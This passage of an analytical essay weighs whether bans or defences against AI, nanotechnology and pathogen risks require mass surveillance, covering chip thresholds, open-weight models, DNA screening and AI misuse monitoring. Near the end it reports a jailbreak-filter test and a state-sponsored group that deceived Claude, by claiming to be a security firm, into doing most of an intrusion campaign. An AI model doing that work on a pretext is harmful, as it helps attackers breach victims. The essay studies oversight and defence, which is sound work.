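Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If computing needs also fell threefold each year, the chips for the 30,000-chip project would fall in cost from almost $1 billion to about $1 million in five years, and to less than $20,000 in eight. By then, Postrel's 2000 version of the objection, which concerned dangerous work in garages, would apply to AI.

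The calculation depends heavily on how many chips a dangerous system would need. If it would need ten times as many as the project in the table, governments have about two more years at the threefold rate. If 320 chips are enough, the number in a run at MIRI's limit, the project would fit on 16 chips in under three years. Nobody knows which is right. Scher and colleagues note that if research continued at its past pace, the smallest group of chips that needs monitoring would shrink to a third of its size each year. The allowance of 16 chips would then have to fall to five after one year and to less than one after three. This is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict research.

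Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold by itself, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could make a treaty's limits obsolete with little warning.

Peter Barnett describes how governments might respond if people learned to train a dangerous model across many small, permitted groups of chips. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored machines or reduce the number of chips that people may own without monitoring. They could also ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. Barnett supports restraint, but these measures look much like the spread of monitoring that the objectors predict. Looking for patterns in everyone's internet traffic would be mass surveillance,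 even if nobody read the contents.

### Models that anyone can download

Peter Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A treaty that only monitors large training runs therefore does nothing to stop people from running a dangerous model once its weights are public.

Open-weight models have matched closed ones within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compared their scores on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap longer.

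Other measurements give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the open-weight model best at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. An earlier comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers may be preparing their open models for the public tests, so the longer figure is probably a better guide to real ability.

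On any of these figures, governments that wait until a company has sold a dangerous model may have less than a year before somebody publishes one like it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card catch up with the leading models within a year. It also lists an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The model's developer, Z.ai, cannot withdraw it from people who have downloaded it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that developers also cannot enforce safety rules on downloaded copies.

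The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even an unpublished model is hard to get rid of. Training spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so a government that deleted everything could not prove it to a rival. Peter Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

To control a dangerous model once it was published, governments would have to monitor small groups of chips everywhere and find out what they were running. Matthew Barnett and Peter Barnett largely agree on this, but Matthew sees it as a reason not to attempt a long pause, while Peter sees it as a reason to stop training before such a model exists.

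### Slower research, fewer chips and shorter pauses

Supporters of a pause can reply that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls quickly today because companies spend so much on research and huge training runs, and a halt would reduce both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives this reply some support. It attributes most of the gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more computing in larger runs. If so, someone with 16 chips would gain less from recent progress than the average suggests, and a cap on the size of runs would slow the fall. The evidence is partly extrapolated from smaller experiments. If the yearly fall did slow to 1.5-fold, the 30,000-chip project would not fit on 16 chips for 19 years.

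Automated research could force monitoring to widen. MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing models, and a model able to do AI research could look for cheaper training methods without any large training run. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem capable of helping much with such research. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the risk would be greater if a halt began now.

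The draft would also let the treaty's executive council cap the yearly production of AI chips at a level that allows for replacements and modest growth. If smuggling proved impossible to stop, governments could ban new chips altogether. Chips last only a few years in normal use, so undeclared ones would gradually become less useful. A cap is a good way to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty, but it does much less against a project that needs only five chips, because the world already has about 20 million.

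A shorter pause avoids most of the problem. At the threefold rate, the 30,000-chip project would still need about 17,000 chips after six months and 3,300 after two years. Those 3,300 chips would cost about $100 million at 2025 prices. Matthew Barnett accepted that his argument did not settle the case for a brief pause. But MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, until researchers have a several-year record of solving the problem of keeping AI under control. A halt that long would require costs to stop falling, and Peter Barnett thinks even a pause of more than a few months would require some limits on research.

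### Limits on knowledge return

MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on spreading training over many sites and on better AI chips. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal unless it advanced general abilities. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research, but they defend it partly because the alternative is monitoring ordinary people's computers, which they doubt is feasible and consider morally undesirable.

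Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge but did not say how anyone would check. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked in forbidden areas, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. They would also track where these people worked and place auditors in some organisations. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who broke the rules.

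How intrusive this becomes depends on whom the agency considers worth watching. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps only hundreds of whom are critical to progress. Keeping track of 5,000 people's jobs is targeted monitoring, though they would lose a good deal of freedom. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know the basics of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might come from a few people with ordinary computers. Interviews with the staff of leading companies would probably miss them.

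The range of banned research could also grow. The draft treaty would cover other approaches to AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, and its examples include brain-inspired computing and connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain. A neuroscientist might then need to ask a treaty official whether an experiment was legal.

Restricting research burdens the general public less than monitoring more computers as costs fall, but it concentrates the burden on scientists and teachers. It also goes well beyond the American secrecy rules on bomb design, which the government seldom enforced strictly.

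### Powers that spread without new technology

Monitoring can also spread because officials find it useful or never get round to limiting it. In 1972 the US Treasury began requiring banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The threshold was still $10,000 more than fifty years later, although prices had risen more than sevenfold. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have raised it to about $73,000 by 2023 and prevented around 90% of recent reports. Banks and other businesses were filing more than 20 million of these reports a year.

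Congress also expanded the purpose of the reports, from mainly criminal, tax and regulatory investigations to include intelligence work against terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. In March 2025 the Treasury temporarily lowered the reporting threshold to $200 for businesses such as cheque cashers and money-transfer shops in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border.

A fixed limit on chips would tighten in a similar way. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before, the price of the most computing power people could own without monitoring would fall from $500,000 to about $36,000 in ten years. Many small businesses and some hobbyists would then own enough to fall under the treaty, even though the rule had not changed.

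The NSA's collection of Americans' telephone records is a more alarming case. A law passed in October 2001 let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. In 2006 the government persuaded a secret court that the law could cover the records of nearly all Americans' calls, because some of them might turn out to be relevant. The records listed numbers, times and durations, and the agency kept them for five years. Analysts could start from a suspicious number and follow its contacts for up to three steps. If every number had 75 new contacts, one search would bring in more than 420,000 numbers.

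In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme's records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Its members concluded, by three votes to two, that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. Congress ended it in 2015. Under the narrower system that replaced it, the NSA still collected about 151 million records in 2016 from orders covering 42 targets. The agency stopped using that system in early 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020.

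The objectors can point out that a power to request relevant records became a power to collect almost everyone's records, and that the public learned of this only through Snowden's leak. But the United States remained a democracy throughout and ended the programme. The case is good evidence that narrow powers can turn into mass surveillance, but only weak evidence that they lead to totalitarian rule.

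### Inspectors who stayed at the gate

Several arms inspections have kept within their limits. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent thirteen years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a forbidden missile. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The IAEA has gained much wider powers since the 1990s and has used them to enter more buildings. It still has no role in watching the public.

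Inspections are not always used only for their stated purpose. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to help it eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Laws that accompany a treaty can also be applied beyond their original purpose. American prosecutors, for example, used the chemical weapons act to charge someone with poisoning a doorknob.

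The most likely reason for the difference is how useful the information is to others. A tax office or the police would have no use for the weight of a lorry leaving a missile factory. Almost any investigator can use cash reports and telephone records, so agencies have a reason to ask for more of them. A register of chip serial numbers is more like the lorry's weight. Agencies would be much more tempted by lists of who rents computing power, files on researchers and the contents of people's conversations with AI systems.

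### What safeguards could do

Limiting the data that inspectors collect is therefore probably the most valuable safeguard, since a later government can't misuse records that don't exist. The MIRI draft calls for narrow methods where possible and for confidentiality. To protect privacy, Scher and colleagues also suggest a rule used by intelligence agencies, which may not pass on shared information without permission from the country that supplied it. But they note that this can also keep the information from oversight bodies, which would make abuses harder to discover.

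Sunset clauses, which set a date for a law to expire, have a mixed record. Congress repeatedly renewed the law behind the telephone programme while most of the public did not know how the government was using it. After the leak, the approaching expiry date forced Congress to decide what to do with the law, and it lapsed in 2020. A sunset clause is hard to combine with a ban meant to last until AI is safe. Governments could instead put separate expiry dates on the most intrusive powers, such as intercepting messages, and leave the chip register in force.

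Courts were little help while they worked in secret. The judges who supervised the telephone programme heard only from the government and renewed it about every 90 days. In May 2015 an ordinary appeals court that heard both sides ruled that the law did not allow the programme. An AI treaty would need courts that let researchers and chip owners bring complaints and read the rules applied to them.

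Shared international control mainly protects governments from each other. China would object if American inspectors used the treaty to steal its secrets, and two rivals are less likely than a single authority to create a permanent world tyranny. But neither government has much reason to object when the other spies on its own people. A government that wanted to watch its citizens could also use the treaty as an excuse.

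None of these safeguards addresses the fall in the number of chips a project needs. The MIRI draft lets the treaty's technical body change both the 16-chip allowance and the definition of restricted research, so the treaty could reach smaller computers without a new vote in any parliament. Governments could instead fix a minimum size in the treaty and forbid monitoring below it unless every member ratified a change. This would keep the monitoring narrow, but at the threefold rate, the 30,000-chip project would need fewer than 16 chips in about seven years. If the minimum were 16 chips, the members would then have to choose openly between monitoring much smaller computers and letting the ban fail.

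## The watching built into nanotechnology defences

Postrel, More and Kurzweil all preferred defences to broad bans. The objection's last premise depends partly on this alternative, since critics who rely on it have to show that defences would give similar safety while restricting liberty less. Whether they would do so depends on what they would have to observe. Some of the most detailed plans for defences in 2000 were for nanotechnology. Nobody has built any of these systems, or the runaway machines they were supposed to stop, so the designs are the only evidence.

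### Drexler's argument against a ban

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many readers to nanotechnology. He imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, and warned that some of them might copy themselves and overrun living nature. He made the totalitarian objection fourteen years before Joy's critics did. Drexler thought that only "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could indefinitely stop other people from developing assemblers. He wrote that such policing, if done by anything like a modern government, would be about as dangerous as the assemblers themselves.

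In his twelfth chapter, Drexler argues that modern biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small, useful steps, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw a line. Nuclear reactors and weapons are large enough for inspectors to limit the size of a secret arsenal, but replicators, machines that copy themselves, would be microscopic, and the decisive advance might come from "some hacker in a basement". To verify a ban, rival countries would have to inspect each other's laboratories so closely that they might as well work together. One country could conquer the rest and enforce the ban alone, but Drexler sees no reason to trust the conqueror to give up the technology too.

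He didn't think liberty would be safe without a ban either. His eleventh chapter warns that states could fill the environment with tiny surveillance devices. Later he adds that totalitarian states that didn't need workers or soldiers might "discard most of the population".

### Controls inside the machine

Drexler's least intrusive precautions restrict machines rather than people. "Limited assemblers" would make only the products their designers had programmed into them. Researchers who needed more freedom would use sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. If anyone tried to break in, sensors would set off a charge that burned everything inside. Information could leave the laboratory but machines could not, so a hobbyist could experiment with dangerous replicators at home with nobody watching. A public review would check each new design before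 anyone used it outside.

In Merkle's central-server design, which he called the broadcast architecture, machines would stop copying themselves if the server stopped sending instructions. Kurzweil noted that this is impossible in biology, where cells carry their own DNA, although he thought nanotechnology might eventually replace DNA with codes from a server.

Neither design requires anyone to monitor people's lives, though whoever ran Merkle's server could record what each customer made, or cut a customer off. The larger difficulty is that a safe design doesn't stop somebody else from building an unsafe one. Kurzweil therefore suggested banning replicators that contain their own instructions. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, favour a similar ban, which Freitas had proposed in 2000 as an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial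 replicators that can forage for themselves. They also quote Drexler and his coauthor Chris Phoenix, who agreed in 2004 that building anything resembling a dangerous replicator "can and should be prohibited".

These bans are narrow, and few people would have a reason to break them if safe machines could make nearly everything they wanted. But a government would have to find the few who broke them, so the defenders still faced the problem of verification. Drexler admitted that limited assemblers and sealed laboratories would only buy time.

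### How Drexler meant to restrain a shield

Drexler expected somebody to build hostile replicators eventually, so he proposed "active shields", automated defences that would work somewhat like white blood cells. He used missile defence to explain how a shield could protect people without giving its owner power over them. A system in space would fire only at a massive flight of missiles, which would make it useless for attacking a country or blockading space. It might even be unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. No general would command it from day to day. Other countries could inspect the important designs, components and stages of production, which would show them what the system would not do, but not how to build all of it. The institutions in charge would work as openly as possible, under checks and balances.

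The fixed function is the best of these safeguards because it limits what even a corrupt owner can do, but it is much easier to achieve against missiles than against replicators. A mass launch is large, hot and unmistakable, whereas a shield against replicators would have to operate almost everywhere and recognise weapons that nobody had yet designed. A new weapon might get past the shield if its owners could not reprogram it, but if they could, whoever controlled the updates might add a rival's factories, or people, to its targets. Drexler hoped automated engineering would solve this, but his solution makes the large assumption that it could do a million years' worth of design work in one year, and that this would be enough to prepare for every physically possible threat.

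Drexler's shields also relied on a dominant power. He thought whoever led in nanotechnology, preferably the democracies, would probably use its military advantage to stop its opponents from catching up. The shields would then face only what attackers could gather in secret "within the protected territory". But the leading power would have to know what its opponents were building, so it would need some of the inspection or spying that had made a ban look hopeless. Drexler recognised that this would be the greatest concentration of power in history. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* later restated his idea as "multipolar active shields", with several centres of power instead of one.

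### Looking for heat

Freitas (2000) published *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* the same month that Joy's essay appeared. He calculated how quickly runaway replicators could consume life on Earth and whether anyone would notice in time. He estimated that a basic replicator would need about 70 million atoms and at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else slowed them, the descendants of a single machine could use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours.

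Distance and heat would slow replicators down. Replicators drifting on the wind at about ten metres a second would take around a month to spread over the Earth from one place, though an attacker could reduce this to about 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced points. Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas estimated that replicators would give off about 100 million joules for every kilogram of material they processed. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would release heat more quickly, so the authorities could detect them sooner.

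Freitas recommended that satellites continuously scan the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots. As the technology developed, scientists would also sample land, sea and air for the nanomachines themselves.

By his figures, a tonne of replicators that doubled every day would give off about 1.2 megawatts, close to the smallest fires satellites can now detect. They would need another 40 doublings to use up the carbon in living things, which leaves 40 days to respond. A tonne that doubled every 100 seconds would give off about a gigawatt and be impossible to miss, but the last 40 doublings would take little more than an hour if the replicators did not have far to travel. Detection is therefore useless unless defences are already in place. Freitas and Merkle reached the same conclusion, and compared the defences they wanted to the fire extinguishers, sprinklers and fire brigades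 that deal with progressively larger fires.

Like a smoke alarm, which doesn't record who is in the room, an infrared satellite or a device that counts replicators in seawater can work without identifying anybody. If runaway machines were the only danger, this kind of defence would intrude on liberty far less than Postrel's inspections of every garage and bathroom.

### Joy's case against shields

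Joy felt calm about nanotechnology after first reading Drexler's book, but when he reread it in 1999 he found some of its proposed safeguards naive. He feared that an active shield might attack the biosphere, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He also quoted Clarke's guess that a total defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but that developing it would produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles. Late in 2000, he told Freitas that a shield against runaway replicators looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

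Joy's argument is a strong one against filling the world with machines that can hunt and destroy other machines. Such a shield would also frighten anyone worried about tyranny, since whoever controlled it would have a weapon in every home. The argument has little force against satellites and seawater samples, which can neither attack nor stop anything.

Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. They thought Joy had finally conceded the point in late 2003, when he said people needed to "give the good guys a head start". He may have conceded less than they thought, because holding back the bad guys would also give the good guys a head start.

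Drexler later moved away from the machines that had caused the alarm. In a letter that opens the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he wrote that there was "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines". Further study had shown that desktop factories would be simpler and more efficient. Freitas and Merkle quote his 2004 paper with Phoenix, which argued that other weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract investment. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, by a member of the extropians' list, had made a similar point. It predicted that the first nanotechnology to matter in war would be weapons such as diamond-hard jet fighters, followed by nuclear weapons in enormous numbers. The writer argued that even if Freitas was right in every detail, that did not show that there was a safe path to nanotechnology.

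Desktop factories would change what defenders had to watch. Drexler estimated that a 10 kg factory could make 10 kg of products within hours. If each factory could also copy itself every five hours, one could become more than a hundred in a day and a half, given enough material. Governments can try to keep a register of AI chips because very few companies make them, but a register of factories that make factories would be out of date almost immediately. Officials would have to rely on limits built into the machines, or find out what people were making with them.

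### Finding the person before the release

Freitas thought replicators that could eat the biosphere were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing them would take a long, deliberate effort. The main danger is therefore someone who makes that effort, and an infrared satellite can't detect that person until the replicators have been released. The chapter on safety, accidents and abuse in *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book that Drexler cowrote, gives "a clear yes" to whether well-meaning but fallible people could use nanotechnology safely, but only "an apprehensive maybe" to whether they could keep the peace against deliberate aggression.

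There might be many such people if the technology became easy to use. Freitas and Merkle describe an Austrian programmer who in 2003 put online a program that generated destructive computer viruses. The user only had to name the virus and click "yes" to the damage it should do. Skilled authors often published the code for their viruses online without releasing them, and the people who downloaded and released them were usually less skilled.

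In an October 2000 essay, Kurzweil was franker than most about what stopping such people would involve. Besides regulators and technological "immune systems", he wanted computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He mentioned that intelligence agencies were already using automated word spotting on "a substantial flow of telephone conversations". This is mass surveillance, since the software has to scan the calls of people nobody suspects. Kurzweil saw the need to balance privacy against protection as one of many profound challenges, and thought it explained the bitter arguments over giving police a "trap door" into encrypted messages and over Carnivore, the FBI's system for intercepting email.

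Carnivore shows how targeted surveillance can depend on equipment with access to much more than its target. The FBI installed it at an internet company to pick out messages covered by a court order, but other customers' traffic also passed through its filter. Later in 2000, a review for the Justice Department found that Carnivore could record everything that reached it if an agent chose the wrong settings. It also kept no reliable record of which agent had chosen them.

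Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he put at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks. He expected a much more intense response to replicators that could kill. Antivirus software has a privacy advantage because it works for the computer's owner, even though it can read every file. A similar device could check a home factory for dangerous designs without reporting anything to the police. It would protect careless owners very well, but someone planning an attack would remove it.

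Intentions are also harder to observe than equipment. Under a ban, an inspector who finds the machine has found a violation. But if a million people own the machine legally and a thousand of them are dangerous, owning one is almost no evidence of danger. To identify the thousand, the police would have to know what owners were designing or saying to each other. A defensive strategy could therefore require more intimate surveillance than a ban, even though it would leave people free to do much more.

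Kurzweil accused people who wanted to halt technology of needing a totalitarian government, a year after he had recommended police surveillance as part of his own plan. The two positions are compatible, because computer-assisted policing under the law is far from totalitarian rule. But he could not fairly count surveillance against bans but not against defences. The objection's last premise has the same problem. Defences against accidents may not require surveillance of people, but defences against deliberate attacks do, unless they can stop nearly everything after its release, and nobody has shown that a nanotechnology shield could do that.

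### Letting citizens watch the police

If some surveillance is unavoidable, the public could at least watch the authorities in return, as the science fiction writer David Brin proposed in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought cameras would spread regardless of the law, and that people would be freer in the second city because they could catch officials who abused their power.

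A government running a nanotechnology defence could publish its infrared images and the results of its seawater tests, and let outside scientists check both. But it could not safely publish everything it learned while investigating a weapon, because that might teach other people to build one.

Schneier raised a broader objection in 2008, that equal information does not give people equal power. When a police officer demands someone's identity card, seeing the officer's card in return is not much help, because only the officer can make an arrest. Brin's answer depends on courts, newspapers and voters who can punish officials they catch. A country that has these could probably run a surveillance system fairly safely for some time. But if its government stopped obeying the courts, it could use the system built to find secret replicator projects to find people organising resistance too, and citizens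 watching this on their own screens might be unable to stop it.

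## The watching built into defences against pathogens and AI misuse

The designers of nanotechnology shields could only imagine what their systems would monitor, but defences against disease and AI misuse already exist. They range from germicidal lamps, which collect no information about people, to software that scans private conversations for signs of violence.

### Vaccines, masks and lamps

Vaccines, well-fitted respirators and lamps that kill microbes in the air all work even if nobody knows who released the germ. In 2022 British and American scientists reported that lamps giving off far-ultraviolet light, which barely penetrates the skin, had cut the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%. Schools and offices might run such lamps all day. These defences don't reduce anyone's privacy, and they are very close to the portfolio of resilient responses that Postrel wanted.

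But people need the masks and lamps before an attack, and a new disease may spread for months before a vaccine is ready. Governments that try to protect people in the meantime often start collecting names. Singapore's government told people that it would use data from its COVID-19 app only to trace contacts. In January 2021 ministers admitted that the police could also demand the data, and had already done so in a murder case.

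Apple and Google had designed a more private system, which many other countries used. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth and each phone kept its own record of encounters, so the police had no central list to ask for. But the design also meant that health officials could not use the system to learn where people were catching the disease.

### Sewage, aircraft and human DNA

Testing sewage lets officials track a disease without monitoring individual patients. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up a national system for this in September 2020. A sample from a treatment works that serves 100,000 people contains traces from nearly all of them, with no names attached. Since 2021 the CDC has also collected nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at airports, without recording their names, and it later added waste water from aircraft. In its first few months the airport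 programme found one new variant of the coronavirus about six weeks before anyone else in North America reported it.

Most of these tests look for a known virus. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that the pandemic exposed failures in American monitoring, and they call for a system that is always ready. To find a germ nobody has seen before, laboratories have to sequence nearly everything in a sample, including human DNA. In 2023 David Duffy's group at the University of Florida showed that it could recover human DNA from rivers, room air and footprints in sand, in enough detail to reveal ancestry and some disease risks.

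DNA in sewage is hard to connect to any one person when the sample mixes waste from 100,000 people, but not when it comes from a single building. Police already have a reason to want samples from smaller areas. *Nature* reported in 2018 that police in Zhongshan, China, had used drug residues in sewage to help find and arrest a drug manufacturer. Laboratories can delete human sequences before storing any data, and a law could forbid sampling from fewer than a set number of households. With both protections, sewage monitoring would intrude on people much less than a log of who buys cold medicine.

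Sewage testing also finds outbreaks late. If infections double every three days, a single case becomes about a thousand in a month, and only then might a city of a million people have enough infections for the tests to detect. An early warning gives doctors and vaccine makers more time, but stopping the attack itself requires monitoring the supplies beforehand.

### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order from a sequence sent over the internet. To screen an order, a company compares it with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the customer is a real person with a good reason to want the DNA. Policing by suppliers depends on chokepoints like this one. Large companies have screened orders voluntarily for years, and governments are only now beginning to require it.

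The American government issued its DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-science grants will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with a program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. Britain has had detailed guidance since October 2024, but Mehta and Hopkins (2026) point out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that it is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

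| Place | Position in December 2026 | Who has to screen | What suppliers learn, keep or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued; full force in October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Customer's identity; flagged orders go to agencies such as the FBI; records kept for at least eight years |
| United Kingdom | Guidance | Nobody by law | Customer's identity for every order, with details updated every 18 months |
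| European Union | Proposed law; adoption expected in 2027 | Everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Customer's identity and legitimate need; suspicious transactions go to the authorities |

The 18-month rule comes from the British guidance, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes it.

None of this monitoring affects people who never order DNA, and even for scientists it is targeted. It is also far from complete. The American policy leaves out private buyers, and according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Congress is considering two bills that would cover every supplier. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter in favour of such a law, *In Support of Mandatory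 Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, reported that members of the main industry group, who all promise to screen, did about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. That figure measures the share of synthesis, whereas the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of *companies* to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). This target is harder to reach because the companies that do not screen are often small. An attacker needs only one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The American policy partly works against this, since the government will publish a list of approved suppliers.

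Several biologists welcomed the policy but doubted it would be enough. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"), quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who worried that someone could split an order among several suppliers so that none saw anything alarming. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that biologists can alter DNA without ordering it, and that the rules exempt machines already in laboratories. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help against natural diseases too.

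Critics of relinquishment expect narrow checks to widen, and attempts to close these gaps do bring more monitoring. Suppliers must pool their records to catch orders split among them. Under the American policy, new laboratory DNA printers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with a limited exception for offline use. Peresson and Stadler (2026), in *Closing the implementation gap*, want European machines to report who is using them, when and in what pattern, within the limits of data-protection law.

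DNA screening is a defence, even though it works by enforcing a narrow ban on supplying certain sequences to people who have no good reason to have them. The same suppliers would hold the same records if a government banned work with those sequences outright.

### Screening an order without reading it

A list of a company's DNA orders can reveal its next drug, so a central screening service would hold valuable secrets. The list of dangerous sequences is sensitive too, because it might give an attacker ideas. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped to develop, hides each from the other. In outline, it works like this:

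1. The supplier's computer cuts the order into short pieces and converts each piece into a number, H.
2. It disguises the number by raising it to a random power r, and sends H^r to several servers.
3. Each server holds one part of a secret key k. Between them they return H^(rk).
4. The supplier's computer removes r, which leaves H^k, and looks for a match in a database of dangerous sequences coded with the same key.

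Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result of the arithmetic. The servers receive only numbers that look random, and no single server has the whole key. The supplier learns whether an order matches something on the list without seeing the list.

SecureDNA hides a customer's order from the screener but not from the company that makes the DNA, which has to read it. Under the industry's rules in 2024, Nielsen wrote, suppliers were to keep every request for at least eight years and did not have to delete or even encrypt the data. He also describes the idea of encrypting the records and giving the key to an outside authority. If a new disease appeared, investigators could check whether it matched any of the records. If one did, the authority could unlock that one customer's name, much as a judge grants a search warrant.

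### Filters and patterns in AI conversations

AI companies can offer less privacy, because their computers must process what users type in order to answer it. The companies can still choose how much of it to store and who sees it.

The least intrusive defence is a filter that only blocks dangerous answers. Early in 2025 Anthropic published tests of filters that scan questions and answers for help with things like chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate of a large set of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, and the model refused only 0.38% more of its ordinary requests. A filter can work without identifying the user or keeping a record. But anyone it stops can try again, so companies also look for people who keep trying.

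In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying misuse without analysts reading individual conversations. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few people, and a final automated check removes any that might still identify someone. An analyst can then see, for example, what share of users want help fixing computer code. When Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

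In September 2024 Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that was producing spam to mislead search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because their overall pattern of use broke its rules, although no single conversation did. The company could therefore trace a pattern back to the people behind it. Clio's privacy depends partly on Anthropic's rules about which employees may do this.

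Google researchers proposed a stricter successor called Urania in 2025. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a report would have come out much the same without any one user. For every possible set of reports,

P(with her conversations) ≤ e^ε × P(without them) + δ

where P is the chance that the published report falls in that set. The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the guarantee. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, her conversations can make no result more than about 2.7 times as likely.

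A method that hides anything peculiar to one person protects ordinary users very well, but it also hides a lone attacker planning a massacre. A company can learn from reports on patterns that its filters are missing a new kind of fraud, but to stop an individual, somebody has to look at that individual's conversations.

### Files, bans and identity checks

AI companies do monitor their users' conversations. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its software detects a user who seems to be planning to harm others, it sends the conversations to a small team of people who can ban the account. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, they may tell the police. OpenAI said it was not reporting people who seemed likely to harm only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

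Anthropic reports that it banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Many of these accounts were probably automated or fraudulent. Around 52,000 users appealed, and the company reversed about 1,700 bans. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, up from 947 a year earlier. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, but not to search for it.

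Some of this monitoring has stopped serious crimes. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. They broke into a few targets before Anthropic cut off their access. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users in under two years.

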